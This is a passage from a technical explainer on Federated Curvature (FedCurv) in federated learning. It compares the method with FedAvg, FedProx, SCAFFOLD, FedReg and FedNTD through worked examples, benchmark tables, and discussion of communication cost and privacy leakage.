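5. It sends back its new weights, its Fisher values and the product of the two.
6. The server averages the weights into the next shared model and adds up the new $u$ and $v$.

In the first round there are no earlier weights to protect, so the clients train as in FedAvg.

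The clients' penalties add up to a single penalty, just as separate EWC penalties for several old tasks do. If $u'$ and $v'$ are the sums left after a client subtracts its own contribution, the combined penalty has a stiffness proportional to $u'$ and an anchor at $v'/u'$.

These steps involve every client, but Shoham and colleagues note that the method extends easily to a random selection. In the version in *An Inclusive and Lightweight Approach to Federated Continual Learning for Cultural Heritage*, $u$ then covers only the clients that took part in the round. With a small selection, the penalty protects only a few clients' data at a time.

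### FedProx: the same pull on every weight

A simpler penalty already existed. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx, in which client $k$ minimises

$$L_k(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^t \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^t$ is the shared model at the start of the round. This is the equal (L2) penalty anchored at the shared model, and it needs only the information that FedAvg already sends. FedProx is the same as FedAvg when $\mu = 0$, the local solver is SGD and the number of local epochs is fixed.

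FedProx also accepts partly trained models from slow devices, whereas FedAvg, as Li and colleagues ran it, drops those devices. In their tests with 90% of the selected devices too slow to finish, FedProx was on average 22 percentage points more accurate than FedAvg, but this figure combines the effects of the penalty and of keeping the slow devices. The best of the four values of $\mu$ they tried was 1 on three of their five datasets, 0.001 on another and 0.01 on the last. They suggest adjusting $\mu$ during training. In two tests on artificial data, they raised it by 0.1 whenever the loss rose and lowered it by 0.1 after the loss fell for five rounds in a row.

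*FedFOR* (Tian, Smith and Kira, 2022) contrasts FedProx's uniform penalty with penalties that treat each weight differently. The difference matters most for weights that only a few clients use. Suppose 96 clients train one model, and one weight affects only the first client's loss, which is lowest when the weight is 1. The weight starts at 0. Under FedAvg, the first client moves it to 1, the others leave it at 0, and the average is 1/96. Each later round covers 1/96 of the remaining distance, so the shared weight needs 67 rounds to get halfway. FedProx is slower because its penalty also keeps the first client from moving the weight all the way to 1.

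FedCurv behaves differently from the second round on. The other clients have Fisher values of zero for this weight, so the first client can set it freely. The first client's Fisher value is positive, so the penalty pulls the other clients' copies towards 1. If they train for long enough, all 96 copies agree after two rounds. In this case FedCurv passes on what one client has learned, as well as stopping clients from damaging each other's weights.

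### Two clients and one weight

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not taken from Shoham and colleagues, shows what happens when clients disagree about a weight that matters to both. Client 1's loss has curvature 4 and is lowest at 0, and client 2's has curvature 1 and is lowest at 10:

$$L_1 = 2\theta^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 10)^2$$

The sum is lowest at $\theta = 2$. Each client trains until it can improve no further, the Fisher values equal the true curvatures, and $\lambda = 1/2$.

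FedAvg's clients return 0 and 10 in every round, so the shared model stays at 5. FedCurv's first round is the same, and it gives the server $u = 4 + 1 = 5$ and $v = 4 \times 0 + 1 \times 10 = 10$. In the second round, client 1 subtracts its own 4 and 0, which leaves a penalty of stiffness 1 around 10. Client 2 is left with a penalty of stiffness 4 around 0. Setting each client's gradient to zero gives

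$$4\theta + (\theta - 10) = 0, \qquad (\theta - 10) + 4\theta = 0$$

Both equations have the solution 2, so both clients reach the joint optimum. But training continues, and the anchors change:

| Round | Client 1 | Client 2 | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 3.60 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.58 | 1.52 |
| Eventually | 0.48 | 2.38 | 1.43 |

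In the third round, each client's anchor is the other's weight from the second round, which is 2. Client 1 minimises its own loss plus a penalty that pulls its weight towards 2 instead of 10, and its weight ends at 0.40. The shared model stays at 2 for one more round and then drifts to about 1.43, while the clients' weights never match again.

The damage is small in this example. The summed loss is 40 at the joint optimum, 40.8 at FedCurv's 1.43 and 62.5 at FedAvg's 5. FedCurv does much better than plain averaging here, but training past the third round makes the shared model slightly worse.

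### The missing first-order term

The reason for the drift is that EWC's expansion has no first-order term. Around client 2's weight $\hat{\theta}_2$, the exact expansion of its loss is

$$L_2(\theta) = L_2(\hat{\theta}_2) + g_2\,(\theta - \hat{\theta}_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}F_2\,(\theta - \hat{\theta}_2)^2$$

where $g_2$ is the slope of $L_2$ at $\hat{\theta}_2$. After the first round client 2 is at 10, the minimum of its own loss, so $g_2 = 0$ and the penalty is exact. In later rounds client 2 minimises its loss plus the penalty, which takes it to a compromise with client 1. At 2.38 the slope of its own loss is $2.38 - 10 = -7.62$, a strong preference for higher values. FedCurv omits this term, so client 1 sees a loss that appears to be lowest at 2.38.

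This error is related to the double counting that Huszár found in sequences of tasks. Client 2's weight already reflects client 1's data, so pulling client 1 towards it partly returns client 1 to its own earlier position. The error is larger for client 1 because client 2 has the flatter loss and its weight moved further in the compromise.

Tian and colleagues identified the same missing term by a different route. They argue that EWC's assumption of a zero gradient fails in federated learning because clients have limited computing power and stop training long before they reach a minimum. In the two-client example, the assumption fails for a second reason, because the clients converge on the penalised loss rather than their own. More local epochs reduce the error that Tian and colleagues describe but not the one in the example. Jhunjhunwala, Wang and Joshi (2024) also list a non-zero client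 gradient among the sources of error in *FedFisher*, their method for combining clients' models after a single round.

In principle, the correction would not increase the traffic. With $\lambda = 1/2$, each client could send $F_s\hat{\theta}_s - g_s$ instead of $F_s\hat{\theta}_s$, where $g_s$ is the gradient of its own loss without the penalty. In the example, client 2 would then contribute $1 \times 2.38 + 7.62 = 10$ to $v$, as in the first round, and both clients would return 2 in every round. Real losses are not quadratic, so the correction would be only partial.

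Other methods include a first-order term from the start. Tian and colleagues' own method, FedFOR, leaves out the Fisher values. It uses the latest change in the shared model to estimate the gradient of the clients' combined loss, and penalises a client for moving a weight in the opposite direction to that change.

Swaroop, Khan and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Connecting Federated ADMM to Bayes*, study methods that give each client its own linear term. These methods come from the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a technique for making separate copies of a model agree. Each round, the client updates this term according to how far its weights ended up from the shared model. When training settles, the term cancels the client's gradient at the shared model. In the two-client example, the slopes at 2 are $+8$ and $-8$, so linear terms of $-8\theta$ and $+8\theta$ would keep both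 clients there. Swaroop and colleagues note that FedAvg and FedProx lack this term and so do not ensure that the client models end up equal to the shared model. FedLap-Cov, a method the paper introduces, combines the linear term with a curvature value for each weight.

### Where the simpler methods settle

Like FedCurv, FedAvg and FedProx can settle at the wrong point. *FedSplit* (Pathak and Wainwright, 2020) analysed idealised versions of both methods, in which every client takes part and computes exact gradients, and showed that they generally settle away from the joint optimum, even on simple least-squares problems.

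For FedAvg, this is the client drift described earlier, which appears when clients take more than one local step per round. In the two-client example with a learning rate of 0.1, FedAvg settles at 2 with one local step, 3.08 with five and 4.68 with twenty.

FedProx settles where the gradients of smoothed versions of the clients' losses sum to zero. Larger values of $\mu$ bring this point closer to the joint optimum:

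| Method | Shared model settles at | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 2 | 40.0 |
| FedAvg, full local training | 5 | 62.5 |
| FedProx, $\mu = 1$ | 3.85 | 48.5 |
| FedProx, $\mu = 10$ | 2.41 | 40.4 |
| FedCurv, $\lambda = 1/2$ | 1.43 | 40.8 |
| FedCurv, $\lambda = 1/4$ | 2 | 40.0 |

With $\mu = 10$, FedProx ends slightly closer to the optimum than FedCurv does with $\lambda = 1/2$. But a stronger pull towards the shared model means smaller steps. Starting from 5, FedProx needs 16 rounds to come within 0.1 of its final value, while FedCurv needs 4. This fits the theory of Li and colleagues, who found that FedProx needs a larger $\mu$ to reach a more accurate solution.

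Pathak and Wainwright note that the methods settle correctly in one case, when all the clients' losses share the same minimum. They add that clients in this position would have little reason to train together. FedCurv would also be exact in this case, since every anchor would be at the shared minimum.

The last row of the table shows that the choice of $\lambda$ can hide FedCurv's error. This is not a coincidence of the numbers. Suppose there are $N$ clients, where client $s$ has curvature $c_s$ and a loss that is lowest at $m_s$. When training has settled at weights $\theta_s$, every client satisfies

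$$c_s(\theta_s - m_s) + 2\lambda \sum_j c_j(\theta_s - \theta_j) = 0$$

Adding up these equations for all the clients gives

$$\sum_s c_s\theta_s - \sum_s c_s m_s + 2\lambda N\Big(\bar{\theta}\sum_s c_s - \sum_s c_s\theta_s\Big) = 0$$

where $\bar{\theta}$ is the shared model. If $\lambda = 1/(2N)$, the terms in $c_s\theta_s$ cancel and $\bar{\theta}$ equals the average of the $m_s$ weighted by curvature, which is the joint optimum. The client models still disagree (0.4 and 3.6 in the example), but their errors cancel in the average.

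The result requires quadratic losses, complete local training and Fisher values that match the curvature. None of these holds for a real network, so $1/(2N)$ is not a reliable setting for $\lambda$. The result still suggests that the best $\lambda$ depends on the number of clients, because $u$ is a sum over all of them. A large sum can also make training diverge. At a learning rate of 0.01 with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty alone does this once the other clients' Fisher values for a weight add up to more than 100.

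### The original test

Shoham and colleagues tested FedCurv on MNIST with 96 simulated devices. They split the images much as McMahan and colleagues had, giving each device two of 192 single-digit blocks. All the devices trained a small convolutional network in every round, with minibatches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.01. The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach three levels of test accuracy.

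| Method | 50 local epochs: 85% | 90% | 95% | 10 local epochs: 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 22 | 30 | 76 | 43 | 51 | 106 |
| FedProx | 16 | 22 | 140 | 33 | 46 | 115 |
| FedCurv | 6 | 9 | 38 | 27 | 35 | 99 |

With 50 local epochs, FedCurv reached 90% accuracy in less than a third as many rounds as FedAvg, and 95% in half as many. With 10 epochs it was still the fastest method, but at 95% it saved only 7 rounds out of 106. Shoham and colleagues expected longer local training to increase the benefit, because their approximation assumes that clients come close to a minimum. Longer training also causes more drift for any remedy to correct.

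FedProx started well and then fell behind. Shoham and colleagues attribute this to its equal pull on all weights, the same fault that Kirkpatrick and colleagues found in the equal penalty on shuffled digits. The learning curves fit this explanation, but the tuning of $\mu$ and $\lambda$ offers another. For each method, Shoham and colleagues searched for the value that reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest rounds and used it for all three accuracy levels. A very small $\mu$ makes FedProx almost identical to FedAvg, so a search aimed at 95% should have found a setting that needed about 76 rounds or fewer, not 140. The FedProx figures at 95% therefore reflect tuning for a different target more than a limit of the method.

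The search for $\lambda$ also gave FedCurv an advantage over FedAvg, which has no penalty to tune, and it used the same test images as the reported results. A server in a real deployment might have no such test set, and it would need a new training run across the clients for every value of $\lambda$ it tried. The paper covers one dataset and gives no measure of variation between runs. It is reasonable evidence that the penalty can speed up training when local training is long and each client holds few labels, but weak evidence about how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

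The search selected $\lambda = 1$, about 200 times the value of $1/(2N)$ that the quadratic example suggests for 96 clients. Small Fisher values, like those on Split MNIST, may explain much of the gap. In *Acceleration of Federated Learning with Alleviated Forgetting in Local Training*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022) later searched only between 0.00001 and 0.001 for their FedCurv baseline, far below the value that worked best in the original test.

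### Traffic and computation

FedCurv takes fewer rounds but uses larger messages, so it reduces total communication only if the saving in rounds outweighs the increase in message size. The table shows how many model-sized vectors each client receives and sends per round.

| Method | Server to client | Client to server |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, FedProx | 1 | 1 |
| FedFOR, new clients each round | 2 | 1 |
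| FedLap-Cov | 2 | 2 |
| FedCurv, server computes the products | 3 | 2 |
| FedCurv, clients compute the products | 3 | 3 |

Shoham and colleagues have each client send its weights, its Fisher values and the products of the two, which triples FedAvg's traffic. Xu and colleagues put the increase at 2.5 times without showing how they calculated it, but their figure matches a version in which clients send only the weights and Fisher values and the server computes the products. For a model of 10 million weights at four bytes each, FedAvg transfers 80 megabytes per client per round, while FedCurv transfers 240 by the first estimate and 200 by the second.

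By these ratios, reaching 95% accuracy on MNIST with 50 local epochs takes FedAvg 76 rounds and 152 model-sized vectors per client, while FedCurv takes 38 rounds and 190 or 228 vectors. At 90% accuracy FedCurv transfers less, with 45 or 54 vectors compared with 60 for FedAvg. With 10 local epochs it transfers more at every accuracy level. Shoham and colleagues' conclusion that the method works without substantially increasing bandwidth therefore holds only compared with the naive version, in which every client receives every other client's weights. FedCurv makes most sense where rounds are slow to organise, for example because clients are rarely online together, and message size matters less.

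Shoham and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic by sending only the largest Fisher values and the matching products, but they did not test this. The saving would probably be greater for uploads than for downloads. If clients hold different labels, their most important weights will differ, so the sums $u$ and $v$ will have many more non-zero entries than any single client's upload.

The extra computation is minor. Each client makes one more pass over its data per round, which adds about 2% to the work of 50 local epochs, although squaring each example's gradient separately makes this pass slower than an ordinary training pass. Xu and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds of local training per round on MNIST and 0.3 seconds on a larger set of handwritten digits, the same for FedCurv as for FedAvg. Swaroop and colleagues also describe the extra pass in FedLap-Cov as minor. The added work becomes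 significant when clients train for only one or two epochs, but then they also drift less, so the penalty is less needed.

### What the Fisher values reveal

Someone might be able to infer information about clients' data from FedCurv's additional messages. Shoham and colleagues argue that FedCurv's messages do not differ significantly from FedAvg's in this respect. The Fisher values are averages of squared gradients over a client's whole dataset, and the server needs to store only sums over clients.

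Xu and colleagues tested gradient inversion, which reconstructs private data by searching for an input that would have produced a client's ordinary weight update. From the updates of a ten-layer network trained on chest scans, they easily recovered text printed on the images, including the patient's date of birth. They assumed a worst case, a single training step per round, and treated the updates of FedAvg, FedProx and FedCurv as identical in that case. The attack used only the weight updates, so it doesn't show whether the Fisher values make reconstruction easier.

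Sharing Fisher values may expose information about a client's data. *SelectiveShield* (2025), a defence against this kind of attack, uses Fisher information to identify the most sensitive parameters, which need the most protection. A server that receives a client's Fisher values can therefore tell which weights depend most on that client's data. In a classifier's last layer, the values for a class the client has never seen should also be close to zero once the network has learned to rule it out, so they could reveal which labels the client holds. Weight updates can reveal the same information, and the added risk may be small, but Shoham and colleagues did not measure it.

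Secure aggregation removes much of the risk from the server. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) defines it as letting the server compute the sum of the users' values without learning any individual value. In the simplest scheme, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its upload and the other subtracts. A single upload then looks random, but the numbers cancel in the total. If a client goes offline before the end, the protocol needs an extra step to remove the random numbers that no longer cancel. Zhu and colleagues note that exchanging keys requires a lot of communication.

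FedCurv suits secure aggregation because the server uses only the average of the weights and the sums $u$ and $v$. Shoham and colleagues saw no reason the two should not work together, but they did not test the combination. Secure aggregation does rule out the lower-traffic version of FedCurv, in which the server computes the products, because the server no longer has each client's separate weights and Fisher values. Clients must then send all three vectors, which triples the traffic of FedAvg. Clients can also add random noise to their uploads, which is the basis of differential privacy.

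Secure aggregation does not protect clients from each other when there are only two. In the two-client example, the server sends out $u = 5$ and $v = 10$. Client 1 subtracts its own contributions, 4 and 0, which leaves client 2's Fisher value, 1, and the product of client 2's Fisher value and weight, 10. Dividing 10 by 1 gives the weight. Two hospitals that trained a model together would see each other's complete weights and Fisher values in every round. FedAvg with two clients already exposes the weights, because each client can double the average and subtract its own weights, so Federated Curvature newly exposes only the Fisher values.

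With more than two clients, a client that subtracts its own values learns only the total of the others' values, which reveals less about each one as their number grows. But if all the clients except one combine their values, they can recover the remaining client's values by subtraction. A group of three or four institutions is therefore only slightly better protected than a pair.

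## How Federated Curvature compares with other federated methods

Since Shoham and colleagues introduced FedCurv, three research groups have compared it with other methods on several datasets. None found a consistent advantage over plain averaging. The methods that clearly beat FedCurv work differently. SCAFFOLD corrects the gradients that clients follow, while FedReg and FedNTD constrain the model's predictions rather than its individual weights.

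### A benchmark with ten clients

Casella, Esposito and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking FedAvg and FedCurv for Image Classification Tasks*, compared only the two methods in the title. Ten clients trained a ResNet-18 for 10 or 100 rounds, with 1, 10 or 30 local epochs per round. The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MedMNIST, a medical collection from which they took abdominal CT scans in 11 classes. They divided the images in six ways:

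- Even split: each client holds a random sample, so the data are IID.
- Quantity skew: every client holds the same mix of classes, but some hold far more images than others.
- Feature skew: clients hold images that differ in appearance. The assignment uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most.
- Dirichlet label skew: each client holds uneven, random shares of the classes (with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5).
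- Pathological label skew: each client holds two blocks of a dataset sorted by label, as in McMahan and colleagues' test.
- Two classes per client: each client holds images of exactly two classes.

The table counts the comparisons in which FedCurv had the higher test accuracy. MNIST appears only in the even split and quantity skew.

| Split | FedCurv ahead after 10 rounds | FedCurv ahead after 100 rounds |
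|---|---|---|
| Even | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Quantity skew | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Feature skew | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Label skew, all three kinds | 5 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

FedAvg won 13 of the 18 label-skew comparisons after 10 rounds and 11 after 100, although FedCurv is meant to solve label skew. A lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 20 in these totals, and a third of the label-skew comparisons differ by less than one point. The accuracies after 100 rounds of 30 local epochs, in percent, show where the methods differed substantially.

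| Split | CIFAR-10: FedAvg | FedCurv | MedMNIST: FedAvg | FedCurv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 78.89 | 78.57 | 71.16 | 90.23 |
| Quantity skew | 76.91 | 76.24 | 89.88 | 90.31 |
| Feature skew | 73.14 | 71.28 | 89.41 | 89.45 |
| Dirichlet label skew | 75.54 | 74.83 | 90.49 | 90.64 |
| Pathological label skew | 61.58 | 67.09 | 83.41 | 84.95 |
| Two classes per client | 62.52 | 39.65 | 58.12 | 56.65 |

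On CIFAR-10, FedCurv led by 5.5 points under pathological skew and trailed by 23 points with two classes per client, although the two splits are nearly the same. The pathological split divides the sorted data into 20 equal blocks and gives each client two. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so each block contains one class and each client holds one or two. FedAvg scored about the same on both splits, as expected. FedCurv's score differed by 27 points, so it is either very sensitive to small details of the split or unstable from run to run.

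Casella and colleagues do not state a value of $\lambda$, describe a search for one or report repeated runs. Their results show how FedCurv performed with one unknown setting, but not how a tuned version would perform or how much of any gap between methods is due to chance.

On the even split of MedMNIST, FedAvg reached 46.00% and FedCurv 88.77% after 10 rounds of 30 local epochs. When every client has a fair sample of the data, there is little drift for a penalty to correct, so a gain of 43 points needs another explanation. With the same number of rounds and epochs, FedAvg reached 89.08% under quantity skew and 86.92% under Dirichlet skew. Training in one place for 10 epochs gave 84.85%. FedAvg did far worse on its easiest split than on harder ones, which suggests a faulty run or a faulty division of the data. Without the six MedMNIST comparisons, the two methods tie on the even split with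 six wins each, so Casella and colleagues' remark that FedCurv does better than FedAvg on uniform data depends on those six results.

They also found that longer local training usually raised accuracy, and that 10 rounds of 10 epochs beat 100 rounds of one epoch in every setting except the one with two classes per client. They could not explain this, but part of the gap seems to come from the one-epoch runs performing poorly. On evenly split CIFAR-10, FedAvg scored 56.34% after 10 rounds of one epoch and 54.89% after 100, so ten times as much training did not improve accuracy.

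### SCAFFOLD's correction for drift

Karimireddy and colleagues, who named client drift, proposed SCAFFOLD to remove it. Each client $s$ stores an estimate $c_s$ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, $c$. A local training step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(g_s(\theta) - c_s + c\big)$$

where $g_s(\theta)$ is the gradient on the client's own data. Subtracting $c_s$ removes the pull towards the client's own solution, and adding $c$ puts the average pull of all clients in its place. If a client starts a round at the shared model $\theta^t$ and reaches $\theta_s$ after $K$ steps, its new estimate is

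$$c_s \leftarrow c_s - c + \frac{\theta^t - \theta_s}{K\eta}$$

This equals the client's average gradient over the round, so it needs no extra pass over the data. Clients send and receive two model-sized vectors per round, which is twice FedAvg's traffic but less than FedCurv's.

SCAFFOLD uses the first-order information that FedCurv omits, but not the curvature that FedCurv sends. Like the linear terms in the ADMM methods, its correction keeps both clients of the earlier two-client example, with curvatures 4 and 1, at the joint optimum of 2. In each round, the clients measure their gradients at the shared weight and then train until they can improve no further. If the shared weight starts at 5, it moves to 0.31, 2.95, 1.47 and 2.30, and settles at 2.

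The same procedure fails when the curvatures differ more. With curvatures of 18 and 2, as in the first example of client drift, each round moves the shared weight to the opposite side of the optimum, 1.8 times as far away as before. Karimireddy and colleagues' theory explains why. For quadratic losses with every client taking part, they show that extra local steps stop helping beyond about $K = \beta/\delta$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature and $\delta$ is the largest gap between a client's curvature and the average. Here $\beta = 18$ and $\delta = 8$, so the limit is about two steps.

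Their experiments show both the benefit and the limit. They sorted EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, by label and divided it among 100 clients, 20 of which trained a logistic regression in each round. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach 50% accuracy, which was 317 when each participating client took one gradient step per round on all of its data.

| Local epochs | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
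|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 |
| 20 | Over 1,000 | 266 |

SCAFFOLD was always faster than FedAvg on the sorted data but did best with a single epoch. When a tenth of each client's data was a random sample, training for more epochs helped both methods, and with 20 epochs SCAFFOLD needed 11 rounds and FedAvg needed 18. FedProx needed more than 1,000 rounds on the sorted data at every setting, but Karimireddy and colleagues fixed its penalty strength at 1 and acknowledge that tuning could improve it. With a two-layer network, SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg was smaller, with 80.1% accuracy compared with 78.7% after 1,000 rounds.

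Recent results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. In *FedVSSAM* (2026), with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, SCAFFOLD reached 75.8% accuracy, FedAvg 72.6% and FedProx 72.2%. On CIFAR-100, SCAFFOLD led FedAvg by 14 points. *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (2026) reports that raising the number of local steps from 10 to 40 increased SCAFFOLD's accuracy from 71.7% to 88.5% on IID data, but lowered it from 36.0% to 30.3% with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Ordinary minibatch training reached 37.3%. These results agree with the theory that skewed data make long local training less useful, even with a correction for drift.

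### FedReg and invented data

Xu and colleagues measured forgetting directly. They recorded the loss on data from the previous round's clients before and after other clients trained. Local training raised this loss sharply when clients held different labels and hardly at all when they held random samples. Their remedy, FedReg, replaces the other clients' data with invented examples:

1. The client takes its own images and changes the pixels in ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the shared model's loss on the correct label.
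2. It labels these altered images with the shared model's own predictions. They serve as a record of what the shared model knows.
3. It makes a second set of copies with steps a hundredth as large and keeps the correct labels. These prevent the first set from erasing what the client's own data teach.
4. After each training step, the client checks whether its total movement since the start of the round raises the loss on either set. If so, it removes the part of the movement that does this.

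FedReg sends only what FedAvg sends, but its local training took about 1.1 seconds per round on MNIST, compared with 0.7 for FedAvg. FedReg is closely related to FedCurv. Xu and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher values of FedReg's synthetic images correlated significantly with those of other clients' real data. The images therefore carry some of the information that FedCurv's clients send as Fisher values.

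FedCurv was one of Xu and colleagues' baselines. The table shows final test accuracy in percent for six of their eight main tests.

| Test | Clients per round | FedAvg | FedCurv | SCAFFOLD | FedReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one class per client | 10 of 5,000 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 93.0 | 97.8 |
| EMNIST digits, one class | 20 of 10,000 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10, random images | 100 of 10,000 | 57.6 | 56.9 | 44.7 | 71.5 |
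| CIFAR-10, one class | 100 of 10,000 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 23.0 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-9 | 100 of 50,000 | 32.3 | 31.6 | – | 50.2 |
| COVID-19 scans | 10 of 32 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 67.3 |

In all eight tests, FedCurv's accuracy was within 0.7 points of FedAvg's. Its one apparent advantage, on the COVID-19 scans, must be due to chance. FedCurv matched the accuracy of single-step training there after one round, while FedAvg needed three, but FedCurv has no penalty in its first round.

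FedReg's large gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may not come only from reduced forgetting between clients, since it gained 14 points on CIFAR-10 even when clients held randomly assigned images. Each of those clients had only five images and trained on them for 30 epochs. The images FedReg invents may also have kept clients from overfitting such small datasets.

Xu and colleagues explain that SCAFFOLD did poorly here because its correction depends on a client's training history, and on MNIST each client trained about once in the whole run. A client that has never trained has $c_s = 0$, so it adds the average gradient without subtracting its own.

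### FedNTD and the classes a client does not see

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning*, found the same kind of forgetting at the level of classes. During local training, clients improved on the classes they held and quickly lost accuracy on the rest, and averaging did not restore it.

Their method, FedNTD, makes the client's model imitate the shared model's opinion of the wrong answers. Suppose a client has a picture of a dog, and the shared model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, "cat" 0.2, "horse" 0.15 and "truck" 0.05. FedNTD drops the correct class and rescales the others to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. It then adds a penalty for departing from these proportions:

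$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \beta \sum_{c \neq y} \tilde{q}^{\,\text{shared}}_c \,\log\frac{\tilde{q}^{\,\text{shared}}_c}{\tilde{q}^{\,\text{local}}_c}$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $\tilde{q}$ are the rescaled probabilities. The client learns "dog" from its own labels and keeps the shared model's knowledge of how the other classes compare. Like FedReg, FedNTD sends no extra data. It resembles Learning without Forgetting, which also beat EWC on sequences of tasks.

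Lee and colleagues compared the methods with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. One dataset, CINIC-10, had 200 clients. The table gives percent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five local epochs per round. In the block splits, each client holds a fixed number of single-class blocks.

| Method | 2 blocks | 10 blocks | Dirichlet 0.05 | Dirichlet 0.1 | Dirichlet 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
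| FedAvg | 40.14 | 64.91 | 28.24 | 46.49 | 62.53 |
| FedProx | 41.48 | 64.65 | 37.19 | 47.65 | 62.39 |
| FedCurv | 44.52 | 62.19 | 33.64 | 44.26 | 59.37 |
| SCAFFOLD | 44.60 | 68.97 | 10.00 | 23.12 | 66.16 |
| FedNTD | 52.61 | 68.56 | 40.17 | 54.42 | 66.12 |

In 14 tests on four datasets, FedNTD beat FedAvg every time and FedCurv beat it three times. Two of FedCurv's wins came with the strongest skew on CIFAR-10. With two blocks per client, it led by 4.4 points, well above the standard deviation between runs of about 1 point. Its third win, on CINIC-10, was within the variation between runs. With milder skew, FedCurv scored 2 to 3 points below FedAvg.

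SCAFFOLD was the best method on CIFAR-10 when clients had five or ten blocks, but its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing, under the strongest Dirichlet skew. The Dirichlet splits also give clients different amounts of data, which may have contributed to the drop.

Lee and colleagues report a forgetting score with each accuracy and conclude that methods do better as they forget less. The score is the average gap between each class's best accuracy in any round and its final accuracy. With two blocks per client, the forgetting score and the final accuracy add up to between 0.95 and 0.99 for every method, because each model recognised almost every image of each class at some point in training. A lower forgetting score is therefore little more than another way of reporting a higher final accuracy, so it supports their conclusion less than it seems to.

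### Possible reasons for the weak results

The four sets of experiments differ in many ways at once:

| Experiments | Clients per round | Local epochs | $\lambda$ | FedCurv compared with FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoham and colleagues | 96 of 96 | 10 or 50 | 1, from a search | Fewer rounds at every target |
| Casella and colleagues | Apparently all 10 | 1, 10 or 30 | Not stated | Ahead in 38 of 84 comparisons |
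| Lee and colleagues | 10 of 100 or 200 | 3 or 5 | 1, the highest of three tried | Ahead in 3 of 14 tests |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.2% to 31% | 5 to 40 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | Within 0.7 points in 8 tests |

Short local training is the best-supported explanation for FedCurv's weak results, because two of the groups varied it and kept the rest fixed. FedCurv's penalty assumes that each client has trained to near a minimum, which rarely happens in one epoch. In Casella and colleagues' label-skew tests, FedCurv lost all 12 comparisons with one local epoch and won 12 of the 24 with 10 or 30. Shoham and colleagues also saw larger gains at 50 epochs than at 10. However, winning half of the longer runs is only a tie, and Xu and colleagues found no benefit even with 40 epochs, so short training can explain why FedCurv is sometimes worse than FedAvg but not why it is rarely better.

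None of the groups checked whether the Fisher values matched the true curvature. The estimates were probably poor in Xu and colleagues' tests, because a client that trains for ten epochs on one CIFAR-100 image will usually fit it almost perfectly, which leaves its Fisher values and the penalty close to zero.

The choice of $\lambda$ probably matters as much. At $\lambda = 0$ FedCurv is the same as FedAvg, so with a search that includes very small values it should never score far below FedAvg. FedCurv's 23-point deficit on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client therefore suggests that $\lambda$ was unsuitable, as do its smaller deficits in Lee and colleagues' milder splits. They list a single value of 1 for all tests. Xu and colleagues searched only very small values, and their FedCurv behaved almost exactly like FedAvg. In two of their tests the search chose the largest value in its range,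 so a stronger penalty might have done better. The ranges of the two searches do not overlap. The more recent *An Inclusive and Lightweight Approach to Federated Continual Learning for Cultural Heritage* fixed $\lambda$ at 200 without a search, and FedCurv scored 63.99% to FedAvg's 63.18% on clients whose data changed over time.

A fair test would search from almost zero to well above 1 separately for each split, and repeat the runs.

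Partial participation is a plausible cause, but none of the four groups varied it for FedCurv alone. If the server adds up only the latest round's contributions, the penalty in Xu and colleagues' MNIST test protected the data of 10 clients out of 5,000. If it also keeps older contributions, their anchors become stale, since each client in that test returned about once in 500 rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues measured the effect of participation on other methods. On sorted EMNIST data, reducing the share of clients per round from 20% to 1% increased the rounds needed to reach 45% accuracy from 143 to 790 for SCAFFOLD and from 179 to over 1,000 for FedAvg.

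Partial participation might even help FedCurv relative to FedAvg when clients hold very few classes. In Lee and colleagues' test with two blocks per client, there is roughly an 11% chance that none of a round's ten clients holds a given class. Some of the previous round's clients probably held it, and their Fisher values would protect what the model learned about it. This is a guess, but it could explain why FedCurv's clearest gain came in that test.

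Chang, He and Hao (2026), in *Fisher-Informed Parameterwise Aggregation for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data*, suggest another cause. They argue that federated methods with a diagonal Fisher matrix lose the interactions between weights and so can't identify which combinations of weights a client's data determine. They don't measure this effect in FedCurv, but Ritter and colleagues' results on task sequences make it plausible.

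## Combining client models at the server with Fisher information

Federated Curvature uses the clients' Fisher values during local training, but its server still takes a plain average of their weights. The server can also use the Fisher values to combine the models. EWC's approximation summarises each client's data as a Gaussian centred on the client's trained weights, with a width that depends on its Fisher values. Multiplying the clients' Gaussians gives one Gaussian for all the data, and its peak becomes the shared model.

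### The Fisher-weighted average

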